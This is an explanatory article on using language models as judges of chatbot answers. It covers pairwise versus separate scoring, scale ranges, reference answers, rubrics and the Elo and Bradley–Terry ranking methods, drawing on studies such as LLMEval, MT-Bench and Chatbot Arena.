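| Judge | Changed verdicts, separate scores | Changed verdicts, comparisons | Correct ties, separate scores | Correct ties, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
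| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.3% | 32.8% | 84.6% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8% | 37.8% | 93.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.2% | 38.0% | 86.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.9% | 32.3% | 88.0% | 7.3% |

On average, a change of style altered 35% of the verdicts from comparisons and 9% of those from separate scores. The size of the judge made little difference. The ties suggest that comparisons do worse because, when both answers meet the criterion and only style separates them, a judge that is reluctant to call a tie will choose on style. A judge that scores the answers separately can give both full marks.

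A judge that gave every answer a 6 would never change its verdict, so a low rate of changed verdicts doesn't by itself make a judge good. To check for this, Tripathi and colleagues paired answers that followed all three formatting instructions with answers that broke one, two or three of them. Judges could usually identify the better answer with either format. When the worse answer sounded more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if it broke only one or two instructions. Separate scores stayed about as accurate as before, so on this task they were stable and still distinguished better answers from worse ones.

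The advantage of scoring answers separately may be smaller on open-ended questions. A judge can easily tell whether an answer has three paragraphs without seeing another answer, but can't so easily tell how good a piece of advice is. No people judged the rewritten MT-Bench answers, and some of the changed verdicts may have been reasonable, since a user who prefers a polite or confident answer to a blunt one isn't making a mistake. All four judges were open-weight models from 2024, and the researchers didn't test judges that reason before giving a verdict, which they left to future work.

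Separate scores were harder to manipulate than comparisons in the study, but that is of little use because the ranking they produced was wrong to begin with. It placed GPT-4, easily one of the strongest of the six MT-Bench chatbots, in the bottom three. To test manipulation, the researchers made the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots more assertive and ranked all six again. Those three rose sharply with comparisons and moved less with separate scores.

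An LLM judge that ranks high at comparing conversations may rank lower at scoring them separately. In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 21 judges on pairs of conversations about the same documents, one of which contained a planted flaw. They ranked the judges by how well each found the flaw, then ranked them again after having them score each conversation separately from 1 to 10. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.81, with a rough 95% interval from 0.58 to 0.92. Other changes to the test altered the ranking less. The correlation with the original ranking was 0.92 when a different model wrote the conversations and 0.97 when judges no longer had to name the type of flaw.

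Tang and colleagues explain that comparing two conversations tests whether a judge can tell them apart, while scoring one alone tests whether the judge has a steady idea of quality. In one of their pairs, both conversations give the same corrections to a user's mistaken claims about a research paper, but one starts with the most important correction and the other opens with a minor technical detail and leaves that correction until mid-paragraph. A judge that saw only the second version might find nothing wrong with it, because every statement in it is true. Good results in one format are therefore only moderate evidence that a judge will do well in the other.

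### The range of the scale

An evaluator who decides on separate scores also has to choose the numbers. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, tested how much this matters. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 2,284 questions from six tests and then judged its own answers on 13 different ranges. Some were ordinary, such as 0 to 5 or 0 to 100, and others were odd, such as −3.7 to 8.9 or 0.74 to 1.48. The answers, criteria and instructions stayed the same. To compare the results, the researchers converted every score to a scale from 0 to 100:

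normalized score = 100 × (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

An answer's normalized score can change with the range of the scale. Across the 12 ranges other than 0–5, 14.2% of the scores differed by more than 10 points from the score on the 0–5 scale, and 5.7% differed by more than 20. The range from 0.74 to 1.48 had the largest share of scores that differed by more than 10 points, at 24.0%.

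Kim and colleagues added two more tests and divided the eight into two groups. On the four that call for judgment, an average of 19.9% of scores moved by more than 10 points, compared with 11.8% on the four with checkable answers. This supports the idea that a judge is more easily swayed when there is no correct answer, but the division is debatable. The judgment group includes IFEval, which tests explicit instructions that a program can check and had the highest rate of all, 26.0%. Moving it to the checkable group changes the averages to 17.9% and 14.6%. The remaining gap is small, and fewer scores moved by more than 10 points on Arena-Hard's difficult user requests (9.9%) than on competition mathematics (14.6%).

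The odd ranges do badly mainly because the judge likes round numbers. In a further experiment, the researchers measured movement from the 0–100 scale instead:

| Range | Score the judge often gave | Normalized score | Scores that moved by more than 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 to 2.04 | 2.0 | 95 | 12.1% |
| 3.7 to 4.7 | 4.6 | 90 | 59.2% |
| 6.2 to 7.2 | 7.0 | 80 | 81.5% |

On the 0–5 scale, GPT-5-mini gave the maximum score to 78.9% of the answers. On the scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave 58.5% of them 7.0, apparently using 7 as the maximum, and a 7.0 converts to only 80 points. The range from 6.0 to 7.0 is just as narrow, but only 16.0% of its scores moved by more than 10 points, so the narrowness of the range isn't the cause. The range from 1.3 to 2.04 also ends at an unusual number, but 2.0 is so close to the top that it loses few points in the conversion.

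Telling the judge to give the maximum score to a fully correct or excellent answer was the most effective remedy. On a set of 500 mathematics problems scored from 6.2 to 7.2, this reduced the share of scores that moved by more than 10 points from 64.8% to 3.2%. On Arena-Hard, the share only fell from 97.1% to 71.6%. "Fully correct" has a clear meaning for a mathematics problem, but a judge can nearly always imagine a better answer to an open-ended question.

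Nobody would normally grade chatbots from 6.2 to 7.2, so the worst figures say little about everyday evaluations. Ordinary ranges end at round numbers. From the published counts, these are the shares of scores on them that moved by more than 10 points from the 0–5 scale:

| Range | Scores that moved |
|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 9.6% |
| 0 to 50 | 10.0% |
| 0 to 100 | 10.7% |
| 0 to 1000 | 10.2% |

The shares are almost the same even though the widest range is a hundred times as wide as the narrowest, so offering the judge more numbers evidently had little effect. A language model can also give the same answer a different score on a second try, which may account for part of the 10%.

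Average scores also changed with the scale. GPT-5-mini's answers to Arena-Hard averaged 97.4 on the 0–5 scale but 93.3 on both the 0–10 and 0–100 scales. A chatbot that scores 95 in one evaluation is therefore not necessarily better than one that scores 93 in another that uses a different scale. When all chatbots are scored on the same scale, the shift may affect them about equally and leave the ranking unchanged.

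Kim and colleagues measured changes in scores, not in rankings of chatbots, but their tests of other judges suggest that a judge's scores can change a lot while it still ranks answers well. When the scale changed from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48, 94.0% of Llama-3.1-70B's scores moved by more than 10 points. Yet it had an 89% chance of scoring a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. GPT-5.4, the stronger judge, was far less sensitive to the range, with 12.7% of its scores moving that much, but only slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones, at 93%.

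The language of the instructions can also affect how often scores change. When GPT-5-mini received its judging instructions in Chinese, the share of scores that changed rose from 10.2% to 17.6% on Arena-Hard. It also rose on two of the three other tests, but fell from 7.5% to 4.2% on the mathematics problems. LLMEval's questions and answers were all in Chinese, so findings about scales from English evaluations may not apply to it exactly.

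### How many levels a judge can tell apart

A finer scale helps only if the extra levels reflect real differences in quality. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (Perez Tapia, Liu and Xue, 2026) cites a result from ELITR-Bench, a 2024 test of language models as meeting assistants. GPT-4 scored answers from 1 to 10, but a comparison with human scores showed only three distinct levels of quality, corresponding to scores of 1–2, 3–5 and 6–10. A 9 therefore did not reliably indicate a better answer than a 6. Because of this result, Perez Tapia and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 2, which has the same number of levels as the three-star scale of LLMEval-1.

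This result shows that a scale can have many more levels than the judge can distinguish. It comes from one judge from 2023 or 2024 on one kind of task, so it doesn't establish that three levels is right for every judge. The top group covered half of the ten-point scale, and most answers by today's strong chatbots would fall in that group.

A coarse scale can still separate chatbots if there are enough questions. Suppose one chatbot earns full marks on 80% of the questions and another on 70%. With the 453 questions of LLMEval-1, this difference would be about 3.5 times its standard error, so it would be unlikely to be due to chance. With 32 questions, it would be less than one standard error. Perez Tapia and colleagues used 32 questions to test three systems that answer questions about meetings. Their LLM judge and their single human rater agreed on the best system but ranked the other two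 in opposite orders, which isn't surprising with so few questions.

Adding questions helps less when most answers get the top score. If two chatbots each earned the maximum on 79% of questions, as GPT-5-mini's answers did on the 0–5 scale, and their scores were independent, they would tie at the maximum on 62% of questions. Only the other 38% could show which chatbot is better. A pairwise comparison would make the judge look for a difference in the tied 62% too, but the judge might then choose based on tone.

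Tripathi and colleagues obtained finer scores without adding levels to the scale by averaging all the numbers the judge model might write, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If the model gives a 6 a probability of 60% and a 7 a probability of 40%, the answer scores 6.4 instead of 6, the most likely number. Two answers that would both have received a 6 can therefore get different scores. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, and Tripathi and colleagues left OpenAI's models out of their tests partly because they lacked that access.

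## Criteria, reference answers and types of question

Whatever the scale, a score also depends on what the judge looks for and on whether the judge knows the right answer.

### The five criteria of LLMEval-1

Zhang and colleagues started from the principle that a chatbot should be helpful, honest and harmless, and refined it into five criteria. The onsite annotators and GPT-4 worked from the same definitions:

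| Criterion | One star | Two stars | Three stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Completely wrong | Partially correct | Completely correct |
| Informativeness | Off topic or lacking necessary information | Too little for a complete answer | Correct and sufficient information |
| Fluency | Many grammar errors | Generally fluent, some errors | Fluent and natural |
| Logical coherence | Confused, full of logical flaws | Some logical problems | Logically sound |
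| Harmlessness | Unethical or objectionable | Mostly acceptable | Fully acceptable by public morality |

Informativeness and accuracy separated the chatbots best. Among five chatbots whose scores the researchers plotted, the top and bottom differed by 0.853 stars on informativeness and 0.776 on accuracy, where the largest possible gap is 2. The two criteria overlap, because an answer needs correct information to earn three stars for informativeness. An answer built on a false claim can lose stars on both, so part of the informativeness gap may reflect differences in accuracy.

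The type of task also mattered. GPT-4 stood out mainly in conversation, mathematics and reasoning. In conversation, it scored 1.125 stars higher than ChatYuan-Large, one of the weakest chatbots.

All 12 chatbots in LLMEval-1 did well on harmlessness, and Zhang and colleagues dropped the criterion from LLMEval-2 because academic questions seldom lead to harmful answers. Dropping it makes sense for a ranking, since a criterion on which every chatbot scores nearly three stars only dilutes the differences on the others. But the high scores show only that ordinary questions rarely provoke harmful answers. Averages also hide rare failures. A chatbot that gave a dangerous answer to one question in 100 and earned three stars on the rest would average 2.98, higher than any chatbot in LLMEval-1. An evaluator looking for such failures needs questions designed to provoke harmful answers, and should count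 the failures instead of averaging stars. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their MT-Bench study largely neglects safety.

### Hints for human judges

For factual, programming and mathematics questions, Zhang and colleagues gave the annotators a hint about the correct answer. When they withheld the hints in an extra experiment, the annotators' scores were 9.79% higher on average. They concluded that hints help people notice factual errors. This is plausible, because someone who has forgotten how chlorine is made industrially could easily give three stars to a fluent answer with the wrong equation.

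Lower scores aren't necessarily more accurate, because a hint can also make a judge too strict with a correct answer that leaves out a detail. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) found this in an LLM judge that graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions by comparing them with official answers. The judge rejected an answer that people accepted in 10.8% of cases and accepted one that people rejected in only 0.9%. It was sometimes too strict with answers that were consistent with the facts but not specific enough. To show that hints make people more accurate, Zhang and colleagues would have needed to check which of the lowered scores were right.

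GPT-4's prompt for factual questions in LLMEval-1 had a place for the same hint. Some of GPT-4's agreement with people may therefore come from the shared hint, and that part of the agreement wouldn't carry over to questions whose answers the evaluator doesn't know.

### Reference answers for LLM judges

A fuller version of a hint is a reference answer, which often includes the reasoning as well as the result. Zheng and colleagues tested its effect on GPT-4 with ten mathematics questions. GPT-4 compared answers from LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B in both orders, which made 20 trials, and failed a trial if it called a wrong answer correct:

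| What GPT-4 did | Failed trials |
|---|---|
| Judged the answers directly | 14 of 20 |
| Solved the problem first, with the answers in view | 6 of 20 |
| Judged with a reference it had written without seeing the answers | 3 of 20 |

GPT-4 sometimes misjudged answers to elementary problems that it could solve on its own, which suggests that the wrong answers misled it. Even when it solved the problem first, it often repeated a mistake from the answers in the prompt. Writing the reference answer separately keeps those mistakes out of its solution. The drop from 14 to 3 is large, but with so few questions, the difference between 6 and 3 could be due to chance.

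A reference answer that a judge writes for itself can't be better than the judge. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked the 40 reference answers GPT-4 wrote for MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning questions. They found that 15 were wrong or reached the right result through invalid reasoning.

They corrected these references and added 160 new business and finance questions, for which financial professionals wrote the references. Six chatbots answered all 200 questions. Human annotators then marked each of the 1,200 answers as correct or incorrect, with three verdicts per answer, and the researchers excluded the 14% of cases without a clear consensus. Five of the chatbots also served as judges. The table shows Cohen's kappa between the human verdicts and two of these judges when they graded answers separately:

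| Judge and questions | No reference | Judge's own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, questions it had answered correctly | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o, questions it had got wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, questions it had answered correctly | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, questions it had got wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

Kappa depends on the mix of right and wrong answers, so it is safer to compare values within a row than between rows. On questions that a judge had answered wrongly itself, its verdicts were little better than chance unless it had a human-written reference. Kappa for the five judges on these questions was 0.03 to 0.18 without a reference and 0.56 to 0.81 with a human-written one. Difficulty alone can't explain the low values, because the same judges graded the same answers well when they had that reference.

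When GPT-4o compared pairs of answers to questions it had got wrong, using its own answer as the reference lowered its kappa from 0.30 to 0.16. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) describes the same problem: a judge that is confident in a wrong answer penalizes chatbots that answer correctly. Zheng and colleagues' method therefore helps a judge that can solve the problem but is easily misled, and does little for one that can't solve it.

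Krumdick and colleagues tested whether it matters that a human wrote the reference, using questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. Across the five judges, kappa was 0.69 with human-written references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers that people had confirmed as correct. This difference was within the margin of error. Kappa was 0.46 without a reference and 0.21 with references that people had edited to make them wrong. Krumdick and colleagues concluded that evaluators can let a model write the references as long as people verify them.

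The design favors references because the human annotators also saw the human-written ones, so a judge given them had the same standard as the annotators. The questions were also designed to have clear right answers. The gains from references would probably be smaller on questions where experts could defend several answers.

### How missed errors affect scores and rankings

Without a reference answer, judges tend to be generous. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judge models on 5,000 prompts and found that their ratings clustered near the top of the scale, because most answers look good in isolation. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, reached a similar conclusion from experiments in three languages.

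A weak judge can still misgrade answers when it has a reference. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), six systems gave 4,530 answers to questions about a type of solar cell, and 20.4% were correct. With the reference answers in its prompt, the small model Qwen3-8B accepted 17.0% of the wrong answers and rejected 7.3% of the correct ones, so the systems' accuracy by its grades was 32.5%. The larger Qwen3-14B accepted 10.3% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.6% of the correct ones, which gave an accuracy of 25.2%.

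The effect on a ranking follows from a short calculation. If a chatbot's true accuracy is a, and the judge accepts a share f of wrong answers and rejects a share m of correct ones, then

reported accuracy = f + a(1 − f − m)

With Qwen3-8B as the judge, a chatbot whose true accuracy is a would appear to have an accuracy of 0.17 + 0.757a. The judge's generosity would therefore shrink a true 10-point difference between two chatbots to 7.6 points, without changing their order.

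The judge is certain to put the chatbots in the right order only if f and m are the same for all of them. Suppose one chatbot is right 50% of the time and another 45%, and the judge rejects no correct answers. If the judge accepts 10% of the first chatbot's wrong answers and 25% of the second's, because the second sounds more confident, their measured accuracies are 55% and 59%. Krumdick and colleagues found a difference of this kind. The models they tested as judges accepted their own wrong answers more often than those of other models, and the gap was especially large when a judge had no reference answer or used its own answer as the reference.

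### When a reference misleads the judge

An evaluator who supplies a reference expects the judge to follow it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this by replacing correct references with false ones. For each question they had one answer that matched the original reference and another that matched the replacement. The judge had to say whether an answer was correct according to the reference in the prompt. These are the results on SciQ, a set of science questions, when the replacement was a random answer of the same type:

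| Judge | Accuracy with original references | Accuracy with replaced references |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

Half of the answers matched the replacement reference, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored 50%. GPT-4o and the ordinary Qwen-3 scored close to that. Lee and colleagues found that judges often rejected an answer that matched the reference because it contradicted what they had learned in training. When the replacement agreed with what the judge had learned, the problem almost disappeared.

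The researchers call this a fundamental limitation of LLM judges and report that larger models are not reliably better. However, GPT-5's accuracy never fell by more than 2.8 points in the published comparisons, while GPT-4o's fell by up to 48.7. The reasoning version of Qwen-3 also did much better than the ordinary one, so reasoning before the verdict may help.

A judge can be right to ignore a false reference. Krumdick and colleagues found cases where judges identified a reference as wrong, rejected it and graded the answer correctly. Following the reference is useful when it is newer than the judge's training data, for example if the holder of an office has changed. But a judge that always follows the reference will also repeat the evaluator's mistakes, so checking references becomes more important as judges get better at following them.

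A correct reference can also mislead a judge when the question has many good answers. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had LLM judges look for errors in summaries of news articles. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone, so chance is 0.5. A judge that saw only the summary scored 0.565, and one that also saw a correct reference summary scored 0.552. Judges that saw the article scored 0.775 to 0.795. Seeing the article also raised a judge's precision, the share of its complaints that pointed to real errors, but adding the reference removed 82% of that gain.

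A likely reason is that the judge treats differences from the reference as errors, even though two good summaries can select different facts. BLEU has the same weakness. Kumar and colleagues found that references did help on questions with a single answer. LLMEval and MT-Bench mostly followed this division, supplying references for tasks such as mathematics and programming but not for creative writing.

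### Objective and subjective questions in LLMEval-2

People and GPT-4 might be expected to agree more when a question has a definite answer. Zhang and colleagues reported that this was so in LLMEval-2, where large differences between their scores occurred on 12.98% of objective questions and 37.05% of subjective ones. But the two figures count different things:

| Type of question | Score | Maximum | Difference counted as large | Share of questions |
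|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Correctness | 3 | 3 or more | 12.98% |
| Objective | Explanation | 2 | 1 or more | 24.98% |
| Subjective | Accuracy | 5 | 2 or more | 37.05% |
| Subjective | Accuracy | 5 | 4 or more | 6.99% |
| Subjective | Informativeness | 3 | 2 or more | 9.97% |
| Subjective | Logical coherence | 3 | 2 or more | 7.87% |
| Subjective | Fluency | 3 | 2 or more | 3.49% |

The text of *LLMEval* describes both headline figures as differences "exceeding 2 points", but its tables give thresholds of 3 or more for correctness and 2 or more for accuracy. With whole-number scores, "exceeding 2" means 3 or more, so the text matches the tables only for correctness.

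The different maximum scores make the comparison even less equal. A difference of 3 points on correctness means that one side gave full marks and the other gave none, while a difference of 2 points on accuracy is only 40% of the scale. The closest match to the objective figure is the share of subjective questions with a difference of 4 or more out of 5, which was 6.99%. By this measure, near-total disagreement was almost twice as common on objective questions.

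That doesn't prove the opposite of the researchers' claim. An objective answer is often either right or wrong, so judges who disagree about it tend to disagree completely, while judges of a subjective answer can differ by a point or two. A fairer test would use the same scale for both types of question and compare Krippendorff's alpha for each.

### Where people disagree with each other

Studies in law offer some evidence on the difference, although they used different tests and judges. In *Beyond Case Law*, two of the researchers graded the same answers against official ones and agreed with a kappa of 0.88. The LLM judge agreed with the human verdicts in 88.3% of cases (a kappa of about 0.74). Results are worse for open-ended legal writing. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) found that automatic grades on a Polish qualifying exam differed substantially from those of the human examiners.

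Human examiners can also disagree widely. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes an essay from a Thai bar exam to which three examiners gave 1, 7 and 8 points. The examiner who gave 1 point objected that the essay left out the decisive section of the law. Three LLM judges noticed the same omission but gave 5.5, 5.5 and 6. These scores are close to the examiners' average of 5.3, although no examiner gave a score near that average. This is only one essay, but it shows that judges who notice the same omission can disagree about how many points to deduct for it.

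Some of this disagreement reflects lasting differences between people, and on questions where people differ in this way, an LLM judge can't agree closely with everyone. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026), researchers gave LLM judges examples of how human evaluators had scored earlier ideas. Judges that saw one evaluator's past scores matched that person better than judges that saw a mixture from several people. If the differences had been random, one person's history would have been no more useful than the mixture.

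### Splitting an open question into checkable items

Evaluators increasingly try to make open questions more objective with a rubric, a list of specific things that a good answer should contain or avoid. The judge checks each item separately, and the score is the sum of the points. A rubric for the two invented answers about the blue sky might look like this:

| Item | Points | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
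|---|---|---|---|
| States that air scatters blue light more than red | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Explains why the whole sky looks blue | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Makes no false statement | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Two judges could easily agree on every line of this table, but the winner depends on the weights. If the last item were worth 3 points, A would win by 6 to 5. The person who writes the rubric, not the judge, decides in advance how serious a false statement is. That decision is still subjective, but fixing it in advance makes the grading more consistent and lets readers see and dispute the weights.

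Rubrics are common in professional fields, where experts can say what an answer must contain. *ProfBench* has more than 7,000 pairs of an answer and a criterion, with verdicts from experts in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) notes that health researchers also have models score answers against expert-written criteria.

Even with a rubric, LLM judges may grade too leniently. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compared how LLM judges and experts graded people's solutions to mathematics problems. The experts insisted on the steps that the rubric required, while the LLM judges tended to reward a plausible approach or a correct final result. In two of the published examples, the LLM judge identified the student's main error but still gave too many points. Stating in the rubric how many points to deduct for each missing step could help.

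Using several judges prevents fewer errors than one might hope, because they often make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 errors by a non-LLM judge on HealthBench, a test of chatbots' answers about health. On these items, three LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if the errors were independent. The median of the three judges' scores was never more accurate than the best single judge, and on one dataset it was 12.8 points less accurate. This comparison favors the single judge, since the researchers picked the best one after seeing the results. An evaluator who doesn't know which judge is best may still prefer the median.

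*GPBam* (2026), a test based on German public-law exams, uses the median score from three judges from different developers. To check the judges, it also has them grade each case's own reference solution, the reference solution to a different case, and a text that only repeats the facts. A judge that gives high marks to the solution to a different case is rewarding legal style without checking whether the answer fits the question.

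## Turning comparisons into a ranking: Elo, points and Bradley–Terry

After judges compare answers in pairs, an evaluator has to turn thousands of wins, draws and losses into one ranking. In LLMEval, Zhang and colleagues tried two ways of doing this, a points system and Elo ratings, and found that the Elo ranking depended partly on the order in which they entered the results.

### One list of results under three rules

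The points system is the simplest rule. After each comparison, chatbot A's total P_A becomes

P_A′ = P_A + S_A

where S_A is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. A win over the best chatbot counts as much as a win over the worst.

Elo ratings take the opponent into account. Before each comparison, a formula turns the current ratings R_A and R_B into an expected score for A:

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

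The actual result then changes the rating:

R_A′ = R_A + K(S_A − E_A)

The constant K determines how much one result can change a rating, and Zhang and colleagues set it to 32. If two chatbots both have 1500 points, the winner gains 16 and the loser loses 16. A chatbot with 1700 points gains only 8 if it beats one with 1500 but drops 24 if it loses, because its expected score is 0.76.

The Bradley–Terry model gives each chatbot a fixed strength θ and assumes that

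P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B)))

A program then searches for the strengths that make the complete set of results most probable. The curve is the same as Elo's except for the scale. Multiplying a difference in strength by 400/ln 10, or about 174, converts it to Elo points.

Suppose A and B meet ten times, and A wins six. Both start at 1500, and K is 32. The table shows what each rule gives if A's six wins come first and if B's four wins come first:

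| Order of results | Points | Elo ratings | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's six wins, then B's four | A 6, B 4 | A 1497, B 1503 | A ahead by 70 |
| B's four wins, then A's six | A 6, B 4 | A 1545, B 1455 | A ahead by 70 |

With Elo, the same ten results put B 6 points ahead in one order and 90 behind in the other. Order doesn't affect the other two methods, because the points system only adds and Bradley–Terry multiplies the probabilities of all the results.

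### Elo in LLMEval

Zhang and colleagues ran two tests of Elo on human comparisons. In the first, ranks still changed noticeably between comparison 100,000 and comparison 100,100, and a few recent losses were enough to lower GPT-4's rank despite its many earlier wins. In the second, they drew 10,000 results at random and shuffled them ten times. GPT-4 ranked first, second or third depending on the shuffle.

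The second test is stronger evidence because only the order of the data changed between runs. The developers of Chatbot Arena had noticed the same weakness. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reproduces their demonstration, in which calculating Elo ratings from the matches in reverse order changed the ratings substantially.

### Why more comparisons don't help

The appendix to *LLMEval* explains the instability with a simplified case. A's answers are always better than B's, and a judge picks A with probability p. Both chatbots start at 1500. Whatever one gains the other loses, so B's rating is always 3000 minus A's. With R for A's rating, the update becomes

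R′ = R + 32(S − 1/(1 + 10^((3000 − 2R)/400)))

The fraction is A's expected score. Between 1300 and 1700 it is close to a straight line with a slope of 0.0023. Substituting the line gives

R′ = 0.9264R + 32S + 94.6

The latest result enters the rating with a weight of 32, and each further comparison multiplies that weight by 0.9264. After 30 further comparisons, a result has lost nine-tenths of its influence.

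Each S has a variance of p(1 − p). If the verdicts are independent, the variance of the rating after many comparisons is

Var(R) = 32² p(1 − p)(1 + 0.9264² + 0.9264⁴ + …) ≈ 7,211p(1 − p)

For a judge who is right 70% of the time, the variance is about 1,514, so the standard deviation is 39 points. The formula doesn't include the number of comparisons, because each new result adds as much noise as the fading of older results removes. The rating is therefore as unsteady after 100,000 comparisons as after a few hundred. The gap between the two chatbots determines their order, and its standard deviation is twice that of either rating, because B's rating falls by as much as A's rises.

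Zhang and colleagues had first calculated a much smaller variance, 1,707p(1 − p), from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve by its tangent at one point. The expansion contains an error, but they attributed the difference to the imprecision of such approximations. At 1500, the slope of the expected score is (ln 10)/200 × 1/4, or 0.0029, and the appendix leaves out the factor of 1/4. Including it changes 0.9264 to 0.908 and gives a variance of about 5,800p(1 − p), close to the fitted figure. For p = 0.7, the standard deviation is then 35 points, compared with 39 from the fitted figure, so the error doesn't affect the conclusion.

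The same reasoning explains the movement between comparisons 100,000 and 100,100. If 12 chatbots are paired at random, each takes part in about 17 of those 100 comparisons. Old results lose about 4.6% of their weight with each comparison a chatbot takes part in, which is slower than in the two-chatbot case because its opponents' ratings don't mirror its own. Even so, 17 comparisons replace roughly half of the weight in the rating.

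Random variation of this size also explains how GPT-4 could drop to third. In the points system, people scored it 0.70, against 0.64 for GPT-3.5 and 0.60 for Baichuan-7B-Align. On Elo's scale, scores of 0.70 and 0.64 against average opponents are only about 47 points apart, a gap that such variation can easily hide.

A smaller K would make the ratings steadier. With K = 4, the standard deviation in the two-chatbot example falls from 39 points to about 14, but a result takes about 250 comparisons to lose 90% of its influence. A chatbot with a badly wrong starting rating would also take correspondingly longer to reach the right one. In chess, letting old results fade is useful because players improve and decline. But in LLMEval-1, the researchers collected all the answers within eight days and never changed them, so early comparisons were as informative as late ones.

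### When points are fair

Zhang and colleagues recommended the points system because it is stable and does not depend on the order of the comparisons. This was a sensible choice for LLMEval-1, which compared every pair of chatbots on every question. When every pair is compared equally often, points and Bradley–Terry produce the same ranking.

Points can mislead when chatbots meet different opponents. In the following invented example, four chatbots called T, X, Y and Z are listed from strongest to weakest. The evaluator has compared only three of the six possible pairs:

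| Pair | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| T and X | 90 | T wins 60, X wins 30 |
| X and Y | 30 | X wins 20, Y wins 10 |
| Y and Z | 90 | Y wins 72, Z wins 18 |

The totals and the Bradley–Terry strengths, converted to Elo points with Y set at 0, are as follows:

| Chatbot | Points | Share of comparisons won | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 60 | 67% | +241 |
| X | 50 | 42% | +120 |
| Y | 82 | 68% | 0 |
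| Z | 18 | 20% | −241 |

Y comes first on points and X third, although X won two-thirds of its comparisons with Y. This is because Y had 90 comparisons with the weakest chatbot, while X had 90 with the strongest. Dividing points by the number of comparisons doesn't correct for this, because Y also has the highest share of wins.

Bradley–Terry corrects for this because its best-fitting strengths make every chatbot's expected number of wins equal its actual number. With the strengths in the table, X should win a third of its 90 comparisons with T and two-thirds of its 30 with Y, for a total of 30 + 20 = 50 wins. If X and Y were given equal strengths, X would have won more of their comparisons than the model predicts, so the program raises X's strength relative to Y's. T and Y were never compared, but the model can place T above Y because T beat X and X beat Y.

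*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) lists three assumptions behind this indirect reasoning. The comparisons must be a fair sample. If one chatbot beats a second and the second beats a third, the first must tend to beat the third too. Finally, chains of comparisons must connect all the chatbots. If T and X had been compared only with each other, and Y and Z only with each other, the data wouldn't show how the two pairs relate. A chatbot that won every comparison would also be a problem, because raising its estimated strength would always improve the fit, so the estimate would have no limit.

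### From Elo to Bradley–Terry on Chatbot Arena

Visitors to Chatbot Arena have never compared all pairs of models equally often, so a points system was unsuitable. The site opened in April 2023, and its developers published the first leaderboard, with Elo ratings, in May. In December 2023, with more than 130,000 votes collected, they announced a switch to Bradley–Terry, which they said gave much more stable ratings and precise confidence intervals. They also listed the March and June versions of GPT-4 separately, which suits Bradley–Terry because it assumes that each model's strength is fixed.

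The basic Bradley–Terry model has no draws. According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), the Arena team's fit counted a tie as one win and one loss, and a clear verdict as two wins for the preferred chatbot. A tie is therefore worth half a win to each side, as in the points system.

Some pairs were drawn more often than others, which can skew the scores if the Bradley–Terry model isn't exactly right. For example, if chatbot X does better against Y than its general strength suggests, frequent battles with Y will raise X's score. Chiang and colleagues therefore divided each vote's weight by the probability of drawing that pair, so that the scores approximate what equal sampling would give.

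Bradley–Terry scores become more precise as votes accumulate. For a chatbot with n comparisons against equally strong, well-measured opponents and no ties, the standard error is about 347/√n Elo points, or about 11 points after 1,000 comparisons and 3.5 after 10,000. Chiang and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals with "sandwich" standard errors, which remain valid in large samples even if the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't describe the win rates exactly.

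### What Arena uses in 2026

Arena still ranks chatbots by Bradley–Terry because, it says, the method is well proven for comparisons, efficient to compute and easy to extend. The code has been public since December 2025 as a package, described in *Arena-Rank* by LMArena, as Arena was then called.

The extensions add terms for influences other than the chatbots' strengths. For example, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a correction in its entry for May 12, 2026. Since March, the site had turned 10% of its ordinary one-to-one chats into battles. Voters in those battles favored the answer on the left and chatbots from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias so that the fit attributes the extra wins to the bias and not to the chatbot. A similar extension adjusts for the style of the answers.

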